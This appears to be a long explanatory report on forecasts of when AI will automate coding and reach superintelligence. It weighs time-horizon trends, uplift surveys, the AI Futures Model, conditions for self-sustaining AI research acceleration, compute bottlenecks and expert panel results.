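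This also hides the disagreement about thresholds. Starting from 15 minutes, Jurkovic's 1.5 months is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's ten years is about 16. On the ordinary exponential those take 45 and 73 months. On the superexponential they take 29 and 37, so a disagreement worth more than two years shrinks to eight months. (These figures leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research, which brings all of them closer.)

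The forecasters gave several reasons for the curve. METR's data showed a recent speed-up. For a person, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. And a true AGI might have no limit on the length of task it can do, although they were unsure whether that would show up in METR's measure. In a common version of the argument, Todd says that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his post replied that being able to finish a multi-week feature doesn't make a junior developer able to run a multi-year project.

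titotal thought the reasons were thin support for one particular curve with one particular rate. To show how little the data could decide, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a few months.

Other complaints concerned the execution. The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10% figure, one of the model's most influential inputs. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. The forecasters preferred a second method, and their write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates they had entered by hand. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" had not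 come from the model.

Lifland read the critique before publication and disagreed with much of its philosophy of modelling, but accepted several points. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped one of the arguments for the curve, promised to correct the write-up, and added uncertainty to the 10% figure in a new version. titotal also withdrew a mistaken claim that the hand-entered dates did not appear in the write-up. The forecasters' main defence was that their preferred method depended less on the disputed curve, but titotal replied that the method still used the curve for its later stages.

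The evidence since then has not settled whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. The graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the superexponential. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026, only a few months later than the graph showed. An ordinary exponential starting from GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days, would have reached four hours in May 2026.

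The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt its model twice. In August 2026 it said that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses": nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and reasonable people choose very different curves. These objections are similar to titotal's. The group responded by looking for measures with a less arbitrary threshold.

### Uplift, revenue and the ECI

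Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the speed of people's work. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is (uplift − 1), the part that AI adds. Uplift has the advantage of being directly related to the milestone. An AC has to replace a company's whole coding staff, and a model of how coders and AIs work together can estimate how much faster coding goes at that point. The estimate is rough, but its range is narrower than 1.5 months to ten years.

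Company revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, because customers have to pay. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It then guesses how much revenue a company would have on reaching AC, and extends the relationship to that figure. The guess is a weak point, since revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company devotes to serving customers.

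Growth rates for the whole industry can also mislead. Todd estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if each company kept growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth will slow and uses five- to sevenfold.

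The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, so a single saturated test affects it less. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Together these figures imply three doublings a year, or one every four months, close to METR's post-2023 rate.

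However, no ECI score corresponds to the ability to replace the programmers, so a forecaster has to convert the score into some other measure to get a date. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, identifies a more basic problem, which is that a point on a capability index, unlike a degree Celsius, may not represent the same amount of improvement at 100 as at 160. A trend that is straight on one scale may curve on another that is equally defensible, and a forecaster who extends both in a straight line will get two different dates.

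### The uplift model, worked through

The AI Futures Project published a simplified uplift model in August 2026, with only three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x at AC. Then

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2<sup>*t*/5</sup>.

The added part starts at 1 and doubles every five months, which gives a total of 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty. To reach 20x, the added part has to grow to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the AC arrives in spring 2028.

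The forecasters set the 20x threshold by judgement. The group's full model gives 32x in the median case, but they chose a lower figure because the model doesn't account for AIs doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

To turn this date into a probability, at least one input has to be uncertain. As an illustration, let the doubling time follow a lognormal curve with a median of five months and a log standard deviation of 0.4, so that there is about a two-thirds chance that it lies between 3.4 and 7.5 months. This spread is invented. From mid-August 2026 to the end of 2028 is 28.5 months, so the AC arrives in time if the doubling time is below 28.5 / 4.25 = 6.7 months. The chance of that is

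Φ( ln(6.7/5) / 0.4 ) ≈ 77%,

or roughly three in four. By the end of 2027 the chance is 26%.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the same spread for the doubling time.

| Change | Doublings needed | AC arrives | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 | 77% |
| Uplift today 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 | 97% |
| Uplift today 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 | 36% |
| Uplift today 1.04x | 8.9 | spring 2030 | 13% |
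| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 | 95% |
| Doubling time 7 months | 4.2 | February 2029 | 46% |
| Threshold 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 | 93% |
| Threshold 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 | 64% |
| Threshold 100x | 6.6 | May 2029 | 35% |

Moving from 20x to the full model's 32x delays the AC by less than four months. This low sensitivity is the improvement over time horizons that the group wanted. A small change in the present uplift can have a large effect, because the model uses only the part above 1. Lowering it from 2x to 1.2x divides the starting quantity by five, from 1 to 0.2, and adds a year.

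All these probabilities assume that growth is exponential and that the model hasn't left out anything important. Forecasters usually adjust them afterwards in case those assumptions are wrong. Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, thought that 70% for an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. Lifland pushes his dates later to account for "unknown model limitations". He did the same in 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder but he forecast 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

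Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date for AC, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three separate measurements would be, because one person guessed the thresholds and growth rates for all three. The group says that it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but that it can't rule out having leaned towards its existing views.

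### Self-reports and timed trials

Kokotajlo chose the 2x figure from a range of 1.04x to 4x. Going from one end of that range to the other would move the date by more than two and a half years.

The low figures come from trials. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks that is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

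The high estimates of how much AI raises productivity come from asking people. Anthropic staff put the effect of Mythos Preview on their own productivity at 4x (geometric mean). In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts this number because almost nobody outside the company knew what the question was. "Productivity uplift" could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

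The last of these is the easiest to answer and the most misleading. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to make a chart that would have taken an engineer a day to make by hand. If the engineer would not have made the chart without AI, the AI has saved much less than a day.

Greenblatt's own guess, on the strictest meaning, was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. In the three-parameter model, using 1.75x instead of Kokotajlo's 2x delays the AC by only about two months. But Greenblatt wrote that if the 4x were true in the strict sense, his median for the AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. Few other facts that a company could measure would change a forecast so much.

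Biased surveys can still help estimate the growth rate. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. If they exaggerated the added part threefold both times, the exaggeration cancels, but it doesn't if their enthusiasm grew along with the models. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos was an unusually large step, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions.

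By autumn 2026, staff's own reports of uplift had become hard to take at face value. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's finding from informal polls and interviews that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their uplift from AI at around 12x on average. In the three-parameter model, 12x is less than one doubling from an automated coder. Yet METR also found that people still controlled the research, and that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Some gap between 12x and 1.9 is to be expected, since progress also needs computing power and the 1.9 is an average over a year in which the tools kept improving. But a company that close to an automated coder should probably look more different from an ordinary one.

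### Benchmarks and real research

METR's tasks are tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR rated the original set for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

In November 2026 METR tried to narrow the gap with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the tasks are much longer than earlier ones, and some require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where judgement is needed. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found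 none of the evaluations useful.

AI companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that their agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Extrapolating METR's benchmark from ECI scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed, but this gap is larger than it expected.

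If the gap stays fixed at 33-fold, it only delays the forecast date by 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would be a much bigger problem for the forecasts.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support both sides, depending on the success rate one looks at. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's logistic curve can be drawn through each month's pair of numbers, taking the middle of each range as the task length:

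| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is crude, and the 80% row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was drawn through. But it shows how the same agents can improve at nearly the benchmark's pace by one standard and hardly improve by another, because they got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. OpenAI's averages also cover very different kinds of work, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

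Which row matters for an automated coder depends on how much damage a failure does. A 50% success rate may be enough if a company can easily check the output and run the agent again, but even 80% is too low if a mistake goes unnoticed for a week and spoils an expensive training run.

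## How do models account for AI speeding up AI research?

An automated coder (AC) could still fall far short of superintelligence. Forecasters who expect both before 2030 mostly expect AI research to get much faster once AI is doing most of it. If the work left after the AC would take ten years at today's pace, it would take two years at five times that pace.

Nobody knows how large the speed-up would be. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate of 2 to 20 times, from research based on interviews with AI researchers. That would shorten the ten years to between six months and five years. Tom Davidson, now at the nonprofit Forethought, has suggested that AI might become a thousand times more capable within a year. He points out that fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest advances in AI today, whereas a company with an AI as good as those people could run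 thousands or millions of copies of it.

Assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research can move a forecast by years. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. This was mainly because the new model included a smaller speedup from AI in the years before that date, and new evidence about AI had less effect.

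### Once round the loop

The AI Futures Model simulates the leading AI company. The company has human engineers and researchers, an AI that does part of the coding, and computing power that it uses to run AI agents, carry out experiments and train new models.

The model treats coding as a large set of tasks of varying difficulty. As the AI becomes more capable, the share of tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The forecasters set the top of the curve above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some important tasks to humans forever. The company's total coding labour is the AI's work plus the humans' work.

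*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three parameters for this part of the model: the coding uplift today, the shape of the curve, and the capability at which AI can do every coding task. The shape matters because a long tail of hard tasks would keep human programmers useful well after AI had taken over most of their work. The capability needed to do every coding task is estimated by extrapolating uplift, revenue or time horizons.

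The next step is experiments, since an AI company learns largely by changing something about an AI model and seeing what happens. This takes both code and chips. More coding labour raises the company's experiment throughput (the rate at which it completes experiments), but by less and less, because chips become the limit. An AC that speeds up coding 32-fold, as in the forecasting model's median case, therefore speeds up research by much less.

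How much the company learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them:

research effort = experiment throughput × value of each experiment.

A company that learns twice as much from each experiment needs only half as many, so better research taste can make up for a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project expects better taste to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion that happens without extra hardware.

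Research effort makes the company's software more efficient, which means that reaching a given capability takes less computing power. Each gain takes more effort than the one before, since the easy ideas tend to go first. Software and hardware then combine:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency.

With four times the training compute and software three times as efficient, the company has twelve times the effective compute. In the model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The improved AI does more of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop repeats.

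To get probabilities for the AC, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the later milestones, the forecasters draw each uncertain number from a range, run the simulation many times, and count the share of runs that have reached each milestone by a given date. (They can later discard runs that don't fit what has happened since.)

Progress after the SAR depends on whether the AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, even with no new chips and no further progress in coding. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity", and most of their fastest takeoffs involve one. If ideas become harder to find too quickly, progress slows until the company has more computing power.

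In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast was higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy. Lifland thought this help could make a substantial difference within a year or so. Kokotajlo called the model the best available of an intelligence explosion, but trusted its estimates of takeoff length less than its estimates of when the AC would arrive.

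### Measurements and guesses

Some of the inputs rest on data. The AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Computing power and staff | Past data and projections, which Halstead calls somewhat rough |
| Current rate of progress | The ECI trend, 15 points a year in August 2026 |
| Coding uplift today | Surveys and trials, weighed by judgement |
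| Revenue or time horizon of an AC | Judgement |
| How fast AI's taste improves | Judgement, informed by one early evaluation |
| How much a shortage of chips limits research | Mostly judgement |
| How research skill carries over to other work | Judgement, and very rough |

The guesses about research taste matter most for takeoff. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate of the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, because of an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. Halstead used 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 3. The three belong to one small group and had much the same evidence, yet their estimates differ by up to 30%. The rate helps determine whether there is an intelligence explosion at all. In an early result from P-Zero's evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans", but only on research tasks whose answers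 a computer can check.

The 2026 revisions moved forecasts in both directions. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision corrected an error that had made the forecasts too early. The model had assumed that AI progress was running at the speed humans alone would have achieved, when AI was already helping. Extending a trend that includes AI's help and then adding AI's help again counts some of it twice. The effect was small when AI contributed almost nothing, but it grows as AI contributes more.

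The August revision also simulates the leading model's training run. In the older version, a simulated company could benefit from a better algorithm without waiting to train a new model with it. Including the training run makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets Lifland and colleagues estimate what would happen if a government or a company cut the computing power available for training.

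Thomas Kwa of METR built a version of the AI Futures Model with only eight parameters, listed among METR's *Notes* for February 2026. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This is similar to the date from the AI Futures Model. Because one model is based on the other, the similarity is not independent support, but it suggests that the date didn't depend on the larger model's complexity.

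### When does progress sustain itself?

In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to better AI, and others only when AI does the whole job without people. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI is enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

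Davidson's argument works in a toy model. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement is harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

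2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2, that factor is 0.71. When the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four, the third takes three, and efficiency becomes infinite after 20 months. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling every six months. If *r* is 0.7, the factor is 1.35, and the tenth doubling takes more than seven years. In this model, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall. A forecaster who thinks it starts above 1 still has to guess how many doublings happen before it drops.

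In the toy model, AI could do all the research and still run out of ideas faster than it gained researchers. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't necessarily follow from building a machine that can design better machines, although I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

For now, AI does only part of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that covers this case. Progress accelerates by itself if

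(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first term, the return to research, plays the same role as *r*. The middle term measures how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves, and the last measures how much the AI improves when the software improves.

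The paper roughly estimates two of the three terms. Software efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. For the last term, ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (or 15 points for a tenfold increase), and the paper assumes that better software has the same effect as more compute. The condition then holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. If ECI scores rise by 15 points a year, better AI would have to increase research effort about tenfold every year to meet the condition.

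The middle term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of 4x. If all of that came from the 16 points, each point was worth

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough, but was getting stronger. They also think 4x is very likely too high.

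The comparison of 9% with 15% is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and each one gives a different threshold if research effort still grows threefold a year:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training only, largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 15% |
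| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training, 2026 estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the loop already sustains itself. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing tenfold a year and software efficiency threefold, the threshold rises to 32%.

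The uplift figure matters just as much. Greenblatt's stricter estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's staff was about 1.55x. With that figure, the calculation gives less than 3% per point, and the loop would have to be five to six times stronger to sustain itself. Naam gives a similar range, roughly 5 to 10 times, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, a sceptical essay from October 2026. Much of the disagreement about how close the loop is to sustaining itself may therefore come from different estimates of how much faster AI makes people work today, which companies could measure.

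According to another METR (2026) note, capability scores lag behind research because faster progress shows up in them only once a company has trained the better model. They therefore can't quickly show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### Chips, waiting and data

A company could have a million AI researchers and still not have the chips to test their ideas. How much that matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists often describe this with the formula

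*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where *R* is research output, *L* is labour and *E* is the computing power for experiments. The quantity σ = 1/(1 − ρ), called the elasticity of substitution, says how easily one can stand in for the other.

Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises 30-fold. If σ is 1 (the limit of the formula as ρ approaches zero), output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it to more than twice its original level.

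In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If ideas that work on a small model usually work on a large one, researchers can test thousands of them with little compute. If they often fail on the large model, each serious test requires nearly a full training run.

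Even good algorithms may need more chips before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is software efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better software adds nothing until the company trains on more chips.

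Lifland replies that a company short of chips but with a vast supply of AI labour would shift to research that needs thinking more than chips. Better research taste helps too, since it makes each experiment more useful. A more capable AI also brings in money to buy more chips, but this feedback loop is slower than the software one and may contribute little before a deadline three years away.

OpenAI's internal data, summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), don't separate the effect of better agents from that of more computing power. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company had given its researchers both. OpenAI expects that computing power could become more of a constraint as other constraints ease.

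Some delays don't shrink however many researchers there are, because experiments and training runs take time. In the toy model's fastest case, where *r* is 2, software efficiency becomes infinite within two years. If no doubling can take less than a month, because the company has to train a new model first, efficiency is instead 4,000 times higher after two years. With a minimum of three months, it is 64 times higher, compared with 16 times for a steady doubling every six months. Retraining time therefore greatly limits how far a takeoff gets in two years, but it doesn't prevent one. Companies could also use some of the efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

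Halstead adjusts the model's output for unknown delays of this kind by setting a six-month minimum for the takeoff from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in a random quarter of the simulated runs. Halstead also gives each run an upper limit of two years, five years, ten years or none, because AI may also speed up chip design, which would make very long takeoffs unlikely.

Data could also be a limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people count as algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and better material for later stages of training. If he is right, better algorithms alone won't improve AI much. Cunningham and colleagues respond that filtering is probably a one-off gain, but that AI might be able to produce the later training material, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Model assumes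 that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data properly would make the forecast dates a bit later.

AI is also likely to help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, because the other step uses as much as before. Some steps are also close to a natural limit. If a piece of low-level code already uses half of what the chips can do, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods when advances speed up further advances for a while before progress slows.

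A lopsided acceleration could also produce a system that is superhuman at improving code and passing benchmarks but has made much less progress at work that is harder to check. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not cover such work. A forecast of superintelligence must also assume that the gains spread to it, so the chance of a SAR by some date may be much higher than the chance of superintelligence soon after that date.

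Whitfill and Cunningham don't think the evidence for any of these limits is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also found no sign of a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The limits are a better argument against an explosion lasting days or weeks than against one lasting two years. Rapid progress could end well short of any physical limit and still produce superintelligence, and nobody has a good estimate of how much progress that would take.

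### Can AI invent, or only carry out?

Most of these forecasting models eventually require an AI with good research taste, which some tests suggest current agents lack. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents managed the engineering for two open-ended research questions but failed to answer either satisfactorily. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their existing findings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, with some attempts lasting eight days. The AI models differed greatly, but none came up with a fundamentally new method.

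Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent doing AI R&D to a robot that quickly picks all the low apples in an orchard but leaves the high ones to people. Extrapolating from the robot's first hour would wrongly suggest that it will clear the orchard. But a better robot can reach higher, so although the analogy implies that the gains from each model will slow, the gains from a series of models may not.

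The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods to correct bad behaviour in other models. The agents improved the scores on all ten benchmarks, and their best method beat those proposed by experienced human researchers. They cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person. But each attempt took only about half an hour to train and was then scored, so the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that worked, which isn't possible in research directions that take months to produce results.

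Taste may be improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made a better choice than the human researcher half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The comparison covers only single decisions, while a project consists of many decisions that depend on one another. At OpenAI, agents took on more of every stage of research between January and August 2026, but they still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can do several days' work on a well-defined task under human direction. Its target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

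These results are consistent with AI soon doing nearly all the coding while people still choose what to study. The main uncertainty in the takeoff is how long this division of labor will last. If the agents' failures at open-ended research are a good guide, it could last for years, but if their research taste improves as fast as their coding did, it could end within months.

### From a date for coding to odds on superintelligence

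A forecaster who has a probability curve for the AC and a view about takeoff can combine them. For each year in which the AC might arrive, multiply the chance of its arriving then by the chance that superintelligence follows before the deadline, and add up the results:

P(ASI by end of 2029) = Σ P(AC in year *y*) × P(ASI by end of 2029, given AC in year *y*).

Here is an example with invented numbers.

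| AC arrives in | Chance | Chance that ASI follows by end of 2029 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 2028 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Later or never | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **23.5%** |

The total is about 24%, and more than half of it comes from 2027, because an early AC is more likely than a late one in this example and leaves more time for the takeoff. Moving 10 percentage points from "later or never" to 2027 would add 7 points to the total, while moving them to 2029 would add only 2.

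Forecasters who agree on when AI will automate coding can still reach very different totals if they disagree about takeoff speed. With the same chances for the AC, the total is 45% if takeoff is instantaneous and zero if it always takes more than three years. Lifland's December 2025 odds, a 30% chance of takeoff within one year and 60% within three, give a total of 18%. This assumes that the AC arrives mid-year and that the chance of takeoff rises linearly from zero to 30% over the first year, then to 60% by the end of the third. The model's own figures of 26% and 43%, before Lifland's adjustments, give 14%.

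The 18% may be too low. Lifland's takeoff odds cover every date at which the AC might arrive, including dates in the 2040s, but the calculation should use only the odds for an AC that arrives by 2029. The reasons for an early AC, such as fast progress in software, are often reasons for a short takeoff as well. But a company that reached the AC in 2027 would have fewer chips for its experiments than one that reached it in 2035, which would tend to lengthen the takeoff. Running the whole simulation from start to finish applies one set of assumptions to both stages in each run, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how the stages are related.

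The made-up 20% chance for 2027 is far below what some forecasters now believe. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since a SAR is also an AC, anyone who agrees must put more than 50% in the first row. If the chance that superintelligence follows stays at 70%, that row alone gives a chance of superintelligence above 35%.

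## What do expert surveys, forecasting panels and markets say?

Most forecasts based on trends and takeoff models come from a few people. Surveys, panels and markets combine the views of hundreds or thousands, and most of their dates are much later. Hardly any of them cover superintelligence itself. They usually cover AGI or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a reader who wants odds on superintelligence also has to judge what would happen after AGI or HLMI arrives.

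### The newest panel results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. It has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments mostly about geopolitics) and about 1,400 members of the public. Its eighth round of questions, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

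For the AGI question, panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all desk work. Panellists also gave the year they expect this agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

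Because those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, 2050 is not the experts' date for even odds. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at about 2057. (This is approximate, since the median answers to the two parts may come from different people.)

The published figures give little information about 2029. A lognormal curve through the experts' 2039 and 2050 points gives AGI about a 1.5% chance by the end of 2029, after the 80% adjustment. A straight line from zero in May 2026 to the 2039 point gives between 5% and 6%. Both are far below the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, even though that milestone is harder. Some of the gap arises because LEAP's system must be on sale and the panel must recognise it, and because the forecast has to allow for wars and government bans. These conditions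 would probably account for a few years of difference rather than thirty.

Wave 8 produced no AGI date for the public, but it did for a nearer milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. That order is a little surprising because in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers late 2025, experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters where the two groups differed. Superforecasters may be correcting for past errors, since they and the public underestimated recent progress the most (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

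In summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, panellists also rated the impact they expect AI to have by 2040. They used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Experts now give a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, well above their 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, but some experts may also think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting every condition in the AGI question.

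Wave 9, published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, and Wave 10 turned to health and wealth.

### A share of votes is not a probability

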